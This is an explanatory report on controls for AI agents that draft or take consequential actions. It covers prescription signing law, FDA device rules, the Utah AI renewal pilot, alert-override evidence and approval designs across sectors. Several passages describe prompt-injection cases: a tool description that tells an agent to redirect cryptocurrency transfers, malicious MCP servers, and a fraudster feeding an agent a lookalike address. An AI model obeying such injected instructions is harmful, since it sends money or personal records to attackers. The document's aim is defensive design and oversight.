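The content is also uncertain. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that Paula Stannard, who heads the office responsible, said it had not decided which proposals to adopt, if any. The office had received 4,700 comments, and more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations had asked it to withdraw the whole proposal because of the cost. The EHR Association, the trade body for makers of record systems, complains in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”*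 (2026) that the draft refers to "authoritative sources" for passwords and encryption without naming any.

### Who may sign the order

State law determines who may prescribe. Every state allows doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to do so, though states differ on what the last two groups may prescribe and how much supervision they need. Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must also have each order dated, timed and authenticated by the practitioner who gave it or another who is responsible for the patient. An AI agent holds no licence, so any order it drafts is only a proposal until a practitioner signs it.

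Many clinics already let nurses or pharmacists renew routine drugs under a protocol that a doctor approved in advance. The protocol works like a permission rule and might allow a renewal if the patient has had a visit and a normal potassium test within a year. A clinic could easily give such a protocol to an agent, and software could apply it consistently, but state laws generally grant the authority to renew drugs this way to licensed staff. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved it.

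For controlled substances, which include opioids, many sleeping pills and most drugs for attention deficit disorder, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) specifies how a practitioner must sign electronically. Its rules, in force since 2010, separate preparing a prescription from signing it. If the patient also asked for zolpidem, a sleeping pill, the process would be:

1. A member of staff may enter the details on the practitioner's behalf. The rules don't address whether an AI agent may do so.
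2. The screen shows the patient, drug, strength, quantity, directions and practitioner.
3. The practitioner marks the prescription as ready to sign. If anyone then changes a required detail, the practitioner must review it again.
4. While the details are still on the screen, the practitioner authenticates with two of three factors: a password or other secret, a physical token separate from the computer, or a biometric such as a fingerprint. Completing this step is the legal signature.

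The practitioner must keep sole possession of the token and must not let anyone else use the authentication factors. Storing the password and one-time codes where an agent could reach them would remove this protection, as it can with a bank's authentication. One signing may cover several prescriptions for the same patient but not for several patients, so a doctor cannot sign a morning's queue of prescriptions for different patients with a single fingerprint, whereas a manager can approve a whole file of payments that way.

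The DEA also applies segregation of duties to access by requiring two people to take part in giving a practitioner permission to sign prescriptions in the software. The software must check its audit trail for security incidents every day, whereas HIPAA requires only that such records be reviewed "regularly".

These rules make it very likely that the practitioner took part, but they do not require the screen to show why the patient needs the drug or what has changed since the last prescription. Lisinopril is not a controlled substance, so the clinic could let the doctor sign that renewal with one click.

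### What 21 CFR Part 11 covers

The FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, are stricter than HIPAA's in several ways. The software must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of entries that create, change or delete a record, and a change must not hide what was there before. A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one person and be tied to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another.

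Part 11 would therefore be a good model for the clinic's approval log, but it does not apply to the lisinopril renewal. It covers electronic records that an organisation keeps because other FDA rules require it, or submits to the FDA. Those rules mostly concern making and testing drugs, devices, blood products and food. They cover a hospital's blood bank and many drug trial records. Clinicians keep ordinary patient notes and orders because state law, Medicare conditions and professional duty require them.

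The same hospital can have both kinds of record. If the patient joins a trial of a new blood pressure drug, her potassium result may pass from the care record into the sponsor's trial database. In 2018 guidance on using care records in trials, the FDA said it did not intend to assess whether hospitals' record systems complied with Part 11, but it does apply Part 11 to the sponsor's database. An agent that copies results from the care record into the trial database would need a Part 11 audit trail for the entries it makes there.

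### When advice becomes a medical device

Software intended to support diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device, which may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, it must meet all four criteria set out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

| Criterion | Applied to the renewal agent |
|---|---|
| It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | It may read a blood pressure from a visit, but not interpret a continuous glucose monitor |
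| It displays or analyses medical information | It uses the medication list, letters and reported test results |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | It recommends the renewal to the doctor |
| It lets that professional independently review the basis, so as not to rely primarily on the recommendation | It shows the doctor the evidence for and against renewing |

The FDA reissued this guidance on 29 January, replacing a version published three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

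The fourth criterion matters most for approval. A doctor can reach a separate conclusion if the screen shows the last potassium result, its date and the specialist's letter, but not if it shows only "renewal appropriate". According to National Law Review, the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the agency now treats automation bias as part of this criterion. But the test is whether the software is intended to make independent review possible, so a developer can meet it even if hurried doctors never open the letter.

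Software can recommend an order without being a medical device. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, lists transparency, validation and human oversight as the decisive factors. An agent that leaves its draft order in the queue can therefore stay outside device regulation if it meets the criteria.

An agent that sends the renewal to the pharmacy itself cannot use this exclusion, because it makes no recommendation to a professional and leaves nobody to review the basis for the renewal. An agent that advises patients directly cannot use it either, since the FDA defines a health professional as someone with a licence, registration or certification, and says that its existing device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. Software outside this exclusion is a device only if it meets the general definition of one and no other exclusion applies.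 The law separately excludes software for administrative support, such as billing and scheduling, but the argument that renewals are administrative is weak where the agent decides whether it is safe for a patient to stay on a drug.

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software gives agent developers little direct help. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically address AI or consumer tools.

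### England's written safety case

Two standards in England require organisations to write down how a health IT system might hurt someone and why the remaining risk is acceptable. None of the US rules above requires the clinic to do this for its renewal agent. DCB0129 applies to the system's manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, treats both as mandatory, and its April 2025 guidance on AI tools that write up consultations told NHS organisations to follow them.

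Each standard requires a plan for managing clinical risk, a hazard log and a safety case report, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in this work, has to oversee the process. For the renewal agent, one entry in the hazard log might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
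| Hazard | The agent proposes a drug that a specialist has stopped |
| Possible harm | Dangerously high potassium |
| Cause | The letter arrived, but nobody updated the medication list |
| Manufacturer's control | The agent searches letters since the last prescription and shows any that mention the drug |
| Clinic's control | Staff update the list within a day of receiving a letter |
| Evidence | Test records with planted letters; a monthly check of signed renewals |

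Dividing the duties between two standards is useful because neither the manufacturer nor the clinic can control the hazard alone. The manufacturer does not know how long the clinic takes to file letters, and the clinic does not know how often the agent misses one. Both must also revisit their safety cases when the system changes, and a new model should count as a change. The standards do not set an acceptable error rate or specify a design for the approval screen. A clinic could write a poor safety case and believe it, but an investigator could later see which hazards the clinic had considered.

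### How often clinicians override medication alerts

Clinicians have worked with approval prompts for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the record system may warn of an allergy, an interaction or a duplicate, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates from 49% to 96%. A 2020 review of 23 studies by Poly and colleagues found almost the same range.

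An override is not necessarily a mistake. Several studies had experts judge whether a sample of overrides was justified:

| Study | Setting and design | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanji and colleagues (2014) | 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, with a sample reviewed | 52.6% | 53% |
| Nanji and colleagues (2018) | Three years of alerts at one teaching hospital, with a sample reviewed | About 73% | About 60% |
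| Wong and colleagues (2018) | 2,448 overrides in intensive care | Not measured; all cases were overrides | 81.6% |
| Poly and colleagues (2020) | Review of 23 studies | 46–96% | 29–100% |

The ranges are wide because the alerts, patients and definitions of "appropriate" differed, so no single figure describes how well clinicians respond. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues found about 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Most overrides did no harm, and the harmful ones were hard to spot.

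Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians for three years and found that they were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. The study was observational, so sicker patients, who trigger more reminders, may explain part of the decline.

A firmer block changes behaviour but can delay necessary treatment. In a randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), 1,981 clinicians received either an almost unavoidable block or the usual warning when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The block stopped the order 57.2% of the time, and the usual warning 13.5%. The trial ended early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A patient with a serious infection may not be able to wait for a phone call, as a payment usually can.

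Overrides of medication alerts are not directly comparable to the approvals in Anthropic's test, because many of the alerts are irrelevant, while every planted command was dangerous. Still, the clinical evidence supports asking for approval less often and about more specific problems. When an agent enters an order, the record system may show its warning then. If the agent dismisses the warning, the doctor who signs later might never see it. The clinic should have its software show every unresolved warning on the signing screen.

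### Agents tested in health records

Much of the evidence on agents that act in health records comes from simulations. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) built *MedAgentBench*, a simulated record system with 100 patient profiles and 300 tasks written by doctors. Some tasks only required looking something up, while others required an action, such as checking a potassium result and ordering a supplement if it was low. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the lookups but only 54% of the actions. That model is now long out of date, and newer ones would do much better. The benchmark tests whether an agent follows a clear instruction correctly, not whether it would notice a letter that nobody mentioned.

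Korom and colleagues (2025), from the clinic operator Penda Health and OpenAI, tested a model in live records in Nairobi. They gave some clinicians a tool that checked their notes and treatment plans in the background and showed green, yellow or red. Clinicians had to open a red warning before going on, but they still made every decision and entered every order themselves. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Prompts can therefore help when they are specific and mostly worth reading, though Penda also coached its staff to use the tool.

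### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah went further than these studies in January 2026, when it announced a pilot in which an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients who ask. The aim is for the agent to eventually do this without a doctor's approval. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms.

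The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agent may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot also excludes injectable drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The patient confirms that they are in Utah, and the agent reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

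Doctors' review is meant to loosen in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Of every decision, but afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | No longer of every renewal |

Healthesystems, a company that manages drug benefits, gives these numbers for the first two phases and says that pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor. Becker's Hospital Review, however, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and if those cases were pooled across classes, they would provide even less information about any single class.

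In the pilot's first five months, for which results appeared in May, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, TechTarget reports. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The remaining 9% amount to about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%), and without prior review those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. About three months into the pilot, the state's AI office had said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. Doctronic's own analyses, which the office passed on, rated the risk from the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate" at most.

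Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors made the assessments. The doctors also knew what the agent had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The evidence would be better if some doctors decided before seeing the recommendation, or if the sample included a few requests that they should refuse. The state has begun an independent review.

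Another weakness is that the agent may not see the patient's full record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the record held by the patient's in-person provider. If a specialist had stopped the lisinopril, an agent relying on prescription history and the patient's answers would find out only if the patient mentioned it. Many human prescribers also renew drugs without a complete record, but they bear professional responsibility for that choice.

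An outside security test found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that fixed blocks prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Existing state and federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position, which it could change. Utah's medical board has asked the state to suspend the pilot, TechTarget reports.

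The pilot has continued, but it was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare reported its five-month results. A licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal, so the published results describe an agent that drafts prescriptions for a practitioner to approve. They contain no evidence yet on how patients fare when the agent renews prescriptions alone.

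## Which requirements carry over from one sector to another

A bank in the EU ties each approval to one payment, and US prescribing law ties approval to a licensed person. A company whose agent sends email or edits files usually has no such rule, but may want to borrow from both of these.

### A test for borrowing a requirement

To decide whether a requirement is worth copying from another sector, a deployer can ask what failure it prevents, what conditions it needs to work there, and whether those conditions also hold in the new sector. If a condition doesn't hold, the deployer can try to restore it or look for a different control.

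A bank's daily transfer limit stops a thief from emptying an account because the losses are all in money and the bank sees every transfer. A limit of one deletion a day would give much less protection against an agent that manages files, because a single deletion can remove a folder holding ten years of work.

There is little direct evidence on which requirements carry over from one sector to another. A proper trial would apply one sector's requirement to agents in another and count the failures it prevented, but none of the experiments described so far did that. AgentBound, described below, comes closest, but it moved a permission system from phones to agents' tools, not between sectors. Most conclusions here are therefore inferences from how each control works.

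| Requirement | Failure it prevents | What it assumes | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval bound to amount and payee | The action changes after approval | A few fields show whether the action is right | Tests of binding for other tool calls, without human approvers |
| Numerical limits with a stop function | Many small actions cause a large loss before anyone reacts | Harm can be counted, and stopping is safe | Inference only |
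| A second independent approver | One person or attacker pushes an action through alone | The two approvers rarely fail together | One comparison of people with an automated reviewer |
| A licensed professional's signature | An unqualified person decides, or nobody answers for the decision | The signer examines the case and has something to lose | Inference, plus clinicians' record with alerts |
| Logs tied to one user | Nobody can establish who acted | The user named in the log chose the action | Reports of agents using people's logins |

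### Whether an email or a medical order fits in a few fields

Dynamic linking ties a payment approval to only the amount and the payee, because those two fields describe most of what a payment does. Almost any action can be tied to its approval in this way, since software can compute a fingerprint of a whole tool call whatever it contains. The approver's task of reading and judging the fields is harder to carry over.

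A person can quickly check email fields such as the recipients and attachment names, but the harm is often in the body or inside a file. A fingerprint ensures that the spreadsheet sent is the one attached at approval, but a manager who sees only "Q3 totals.xlsx" does not know that a hidden sheet lists the customers. The approval screen needs an extra line, such as "contains 2,140 customer records", and software has to work that out. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen showed them facts like this.

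A medical order fits into fields more neatly: patient, drug, dose, route, frequency and duration. But the same lisinopril prescription can suit one patient and endanger another whose potassium is high, so the approver also needs current facts about the patient. A payment that was correct in the morning is normally still correct at noon, whereas a new blood test can show that an unchanged medical order is dangerous. Approval of a medical order should therefore lapse when a relevant result arrives, as well as when someone edits the order.

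Some orders are also shorthand. "Continue home medications" stands for a list that may change between the signature and the next dose, so the software should write out the list before the doctor signs.

Design Pty Ltd's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB about its draft practices for AI, objects that the draft relies on human approval without addressing how someone creates an approval, proves it and verifies it later. European payment law specifies how to do this for two fields of a payment, and the US rules on controlled drugs specify it for a prescription. For most emails and ordinary orders, the deployer has to decide how to do it.

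### Counting harm and stopping safely

Trading orders are easy to add up against a limit because each has a price. For email, limiting the number of recipients or personal records is better than limiting messages per hour, which would stop an agent from flooding customers but not from sending the whole customer list in one message. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) suggests watching for agents that open more customer records or query more databases than their task needs, and a company could turn that into a fixed limit.

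Medicine has maximum doses, but the safe maximum can depend on the patient's weight and kidney function. Doses also add up across prescribers, whose orders may be in separate record systems. A limit on the total works only if all the orders pass through one enforcement point, as a broker's orders do before they reach the market.

The assumption that an agent can be stopped safely is weaker in a clinic than on an exchange. Suppose an agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and someone stops it after it cancels the old drug but before it orders the new one. The patient then has neither. The software should treat the two changes as one step, or alert a clinician at once if the agent stops between them. The FSB draft describes a "kill switch" that can range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people, and the handover suits a clinic better. Stopping an agent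 that sends email is nearly always safe, because a late message usually does less harm than a wrong one.

### A second approver who fails for different reasons

Segregation of duties depends on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. MSP Advisory, another respondent to the FSB, warns that a reviewer can be formally independent and still share the builder's assumptions, incentives or constraints. It wants a requirement that failures in automated checkers be independent of failures in the systems they check. Otherwise, it argues, many firms' controls could fail together.

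When the automated reviewer missed a command in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught it less than half as often as they would have if their errors had been independent of the reviewer's. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise, so adding a person after the reviewer helped less than one would expect from their separate scores.

An office that requires a second approval should give the second approver evidence from a different source, because two managers who read the same agent-written summary are likely to miss the same omission. A pharmacist who checks a doctor's prescription is a better model, because the pharmacy may have its own record of what else the patient takes.

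The FSB draft suggests dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a set value. A monetary threshold works poorly for email or medicine, where an action involving little or no money can do great harm. Delay is also more dangerous in medicine, as the trial of firm blocks on warfarin orders suggested. Someone who uses an agent at home may have no second person to give approval.

### What a professional's signature adds

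A doctor's signature on an order means more than consent, because the doctor has passed examinations, owes a duty to the patient and can lose the licence to practise. A manager who approves an email with an attachment has authority from the employer, but usually has no licence and no professional duty to the people named in the attachment.

A company can copy part of this arrangement by naming one approver for each kind of action, training that person, and protecting their right to refuse. But it cannot create a licensing body to bar careless approvers from the occupation. Finance has a partial equivalent, since US brokers must register the people mainly responsible for trading algorithms.

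Licensed professionals can still be inattentive, as the high override rates for medication alerts suggest. The law firm Jones Walker argues that better training cannot overcome automation bias, because the bias is a predictable response to a reliable system. In its example, a system is right 99.7% of the time, so doubting any one output can feel irrational. Someone who approves 50 of that system's proposals a day would see a wrong one about every seven working days, after more than 300 correct ones.

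The FSB draft recommends investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent proposes, or override it so often that the agent may be pursuing the wrong aims. That check carries over to any sector that keeps approval records. A long run of approvals is only a reason to look closer, since the agent may have been right.

### Logs that name one user

Rules that require a unique name for each user are based on the assumption that the person who logged in also chose the action. That assumption fails when an agent chooses the action, even in hospitals, so applying the requirement unchanged to an office suite would leave the same gap. The FSB draft calls for firms to assign each agent its own identifier and to document the tools it used and the steps it took.

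Every sector needs such a record because disputes can arise in any of them. Stephen T, who answered the FSB's consultation as an individual, points out that a customer, a business partner or the institution itself may later deny that an agent's action was authorised. A firm will struggle to defend itself if it cannot show who authorised what, within which limits, and what the agent then did. The same would be true of a hospital accused of releasing the wrong file.

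Two sectors can have the same logging requirement and still keep different kinds of logs. GFMA reports that major AI providers often supply their own guardrails, audit logs and control interfaces, and that firms using several providers may have to build separate monitoring for each. Even within one bank, the logging set up for one vendor's agent may therefore not work for another's.

### Android permissions for agents' tools

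*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) adapts Android's permission system for agents. Android apps declare which phone resources they need, such as the camera or the internet, and the operating system blocks the rest. MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents, often run with all the access of the user who started them. Both settings share the problem of software having more access than its job requires.

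The researchers collected 16 uses of agents from 11 papers and matched the actions in each to Android permissions. They then compared the result with Apple's permission system for Mac computers and made three changes:

- They removed permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors.
- They merged permissions that they did not need to separate, such as precise and approximate location.
- They added permissions for desktop programs, covering the clipboard, other running programs and environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords or keys.

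The final list has 18 permissions. A developer declares the ones a server needs in a file called a manifest, and the user narrows them when the server runs. For example, the user can limit "read files" to one folder and "use the network" to one web address. AgentBound runs the server inside a container, an isolated environment that blocks any access outside those limits. A model can draft manifests from the code of the thousands of existing servers that lack them.

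| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drafting manifests for 296 popular servers | The list covered the resources they used |
| Asking the developers of 96 servers to check the drafts | 17 accepted, 4 rejected, 4 still under discussion, 71 no reply |
| Comparing 48 drafts with manifests written by hand | 28 identical; 787 of 816 individual entries matched |
| Running 14 malicious servers from two public collections | 8 stopped, 5 not stopped, 1 dependent on the form of attack |
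| Measuring the delay | About 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at the start, then under a millisecond per operation |

Bühler and colleagues report that developers judged 80.9% of the drafts accurate. That figure comes from the 21 developers who gave a final answer, who may differ from the 71 who did not. The match with handwritten manifests is stronger evidence, although many of the 816 entries were easy to get right because few servers need a camera or a microphone. Most mismatches were permissions missing from the draft. A missing permission would stop part of a server from working but would not give it extra access.

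The original Android list caused mistakes when the researchers used it unchanged. A few servers used a debugging tool to control a phone attached to the computer, so they needed permission to run commands. Under the Android list, they appeared to need phone permissions such as reading text messages. A deployer that copied the list unchanged would have approved a harmless-sounding permission instead of a powerful one.

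AgentBound stopped a map server that secretly switched to an attacker's address, because the container allowed only the real address. It did not stop a clock tool whose description instructed the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the wallet tool was allowed to make transfers and the attack changed only the recipient. The false invoice would get through for the same reason.

The categories of access therefore carried over with moderate changes, but they cannot replace a rule about the right recipient. The study also does not show whether ordinary users would narrow the permissions sensibly, because only one tester gave consent in the security tests.

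### Whether to treat agents like employees

Companies already have rules, often in a staff handbook, for people who act on their behalf. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, recommend adapting those rules for AI agents. They reason that a company keeps its legal duties when it delegates work to AI, and that regulators increasingly expect it to deal with unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision.

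The lawyers advise companies to distinguish what an agent can reach from what it has authority to do, as they would for an employee with a master key. Technical limits, approval steps and logs should back up the written instructions. Companies should periodically test agents that have significant authority, including by trying to manipulate them into exceeding it. If an agent oversteps, the company can restrict, reconfigure, retrain, suspend or retire it. The lawyers accept that no set of controls can rule out misconduct, but argue that good controls reduce the risk and help a company show that it governed the agent responsibly.

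The FSB, by contrast, moved away from treating agents like employees. Its June draft suggested adapting human resources controls as the number of agents grows, treating them as "synthetic employees". UK Finance asked the FSB to make clear that this was an illustration and not an expected approach. The FSB dropped the idea from the final text in October. According to CNA, it instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

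Security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly warn that governance designed for people does not always translate well to agents, as quoted in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. O'Reilly's *We All Built Agents. Nobody Built HR* gives a practical reason. People are unpredictable too, but hiring, contracts, laws and social norms developed to manage that. An employee who is lying or confused may be caught in an inconsistency, whereas a model's invented answer can look the same as an accurate one. An agent may also follow a hidden instruction that most employees would ignore.

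Employee controls that limit what a person can do, such as spending limits, restricted access, separate approval and suspension, carry over to AI agents because they assume nothing about how the person thinks. Contracts, promotion and the threat of dismissal work by shaping what a person wants to do. They assume someone who expects consequences and remembers them, and a deployer has little reason to rely on an agent to do either.

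An employee's good record is also better evidence than an agent's, because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. A fault in a model affects every copy of it at once, while an employee's bad judgement affects only that employee's work. A probation period therefore carries over only if the company repeats it whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change.

Most of what the lawyers recommend limits what an agent can do, so the FSB's objection would not rule it out. The FSB still recommends human approval for agents, with clear triggers based on risk. The two sides disagree more about the label than about the controls. The label could still do harm, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to notice and question an odd request.

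### One document in four settings

Suppose Maria, who lives in the United States, wants her lawyer to have a document that contains her name, address and date of birth. She could use an agent in her browser to send a tax form. Her employer's agent could email her pay record, her bank's agent could send an account statement, or a hospital's agent a summary of her treatment. All four agents face the same danger, a message from a fraudster who poses as the lawyer and gives a lookalike address.

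The table combines what the law requires with what would be sensible practice.

| Setting | Identity | Permission | Approval | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Maria's login, with the agent's steps marked as the agent's | Open one file and upload it only to the lawyer's site | Maria, who sees the file and the site's address before the upload | The file, address and time, saved outside the agent's chat |
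| Office suite | The agent's own identity, linked to the payroll employee it acts for | Read Maria's pay record and email only addresses that the company has checked | The payroll employee, because the data is leaving the company | Maria's request, the exact attachment, the approval and the recipient |
| Bank | The agent's own identity, linked to a staff member, with proof that the request came from Maria | Send only the statements she named, to the recipient she confirmed | Maria, in the bank's app, or a staff member if the details do not match | Her instruction, the document sent and confirmation of delivery |
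| Hospital | The agent's own identity, linked to a records clerk | Open and send only the pages that Maria's signed authorisation covers | The clerk, who compares the pages and the recipient with the authorisation | The authorisation, the pages sent and every record the agent opened |

In the browser, Maria is both the person making the request and the person whose data is at risk, so no sector rule protects her from her own agent. The product determines whether she is asked to confirm an action. The lawyer's website will probably record the agent's upload as hers.

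The employer has more control than Maria because it can have its mail system refuse unfamiliar outside addresses. But it also has a conflict of interest, since the payroll employee approves the message while a leak would mainly hurt Maria. The address should therefore come from Maria through a channel the company already trusts, such as its staff portal, not from the email requesting the document.

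US privacy rules allow the bank to send the statement at Maria's direction, but they don't protect the document the way European law protects a payment. Even in the EU, dynamic linking would not apply to the statement, because no money moves. An agent might need Maria's approval of the exact payee to send €50, yet be able to send a statement listing ten years of payments under a looser procedure. A bank could close this gap by using its payment approval screen for documents, showing the recipient and the period covered. The same fingerprint technique would tie Maria's approval to the file.

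At the hospital, HIPAA generally requires Maria's signed authorisation before her records go to a lawyer. The form has to describe the information and identify the recipient, so it already contains most of what a permission rule needs. Software could check the agent's message against it. The hospital must keep the form for six years. No doctor has to sign the message, because it releases a record rather than ordering treatment.

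### The common core and what each setting adds

Some controls are the same in all four settings. The record distinguishes the agent from the person it acts for. Software outside the model checks the recipient and the document against a source that the agent cannot edit. If a person approves, the software sends exactly what that person saw. The record links the request, the approval and the message. Under Surapani and colleagues' standard, an action must be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated and open to challenge. This standard would fit any of these organisations without changes for its sector.

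The shared core of requirements does not include human approval of every action. GFMA argues that for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts and independent tests may work better than manual steps that add nothing. GFMA represents financial firms that would save money if regulators agreed, but the experiments on approval fatigue support its argument. If Maria's employer sends the same payroll file to the same accountant every month, a rule that fixes the recipient and file type would probably protect her better than another identical approval prompt.

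Sector law adds rules about consent and record-keeping, such as whether Maria must sign a form, how long the sender keeps it and who may demand to see it. These rules carry over badly because they reflect the kind of information each sector handles. A hospital's form would be excessive for a restaurant booking that includes a name and a phone number. In the EU, general data protection law fills some of the gaps. It would apply to the employer, the bank and the hospital, but not to Maria's purely personal use of her own agent.

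Whether an action can be reversed affects when it has to be checked. Nobody can make a recipient forget a document, so a check after sending comes too late. A deployer can sometimes make sending reversible. It could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, or send a link that requires the recipient to log in and that the sender can disable. If the agent used the wrong address, someone could then disable the link before a stranger opened it. The hold would be useless if nobody checked the queue, and dangerous for an urgent message to a hospital ward.

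Professional duty affects who may approve an agent's action. The records clerk can release Maria's treatment summary to her lawyer because the clerk only has to check that the release stays within the limits set by the signed form. If the agent added a sentence advising Maria to stop taking a drug, the clerk would have no authority to approve it, even though the recipient, file and software were the same. The hospital's permission rule would have to separate existing records from new clinical advice, and send the advice to a clinician who can examine the evidence and take responsibility for the decision.
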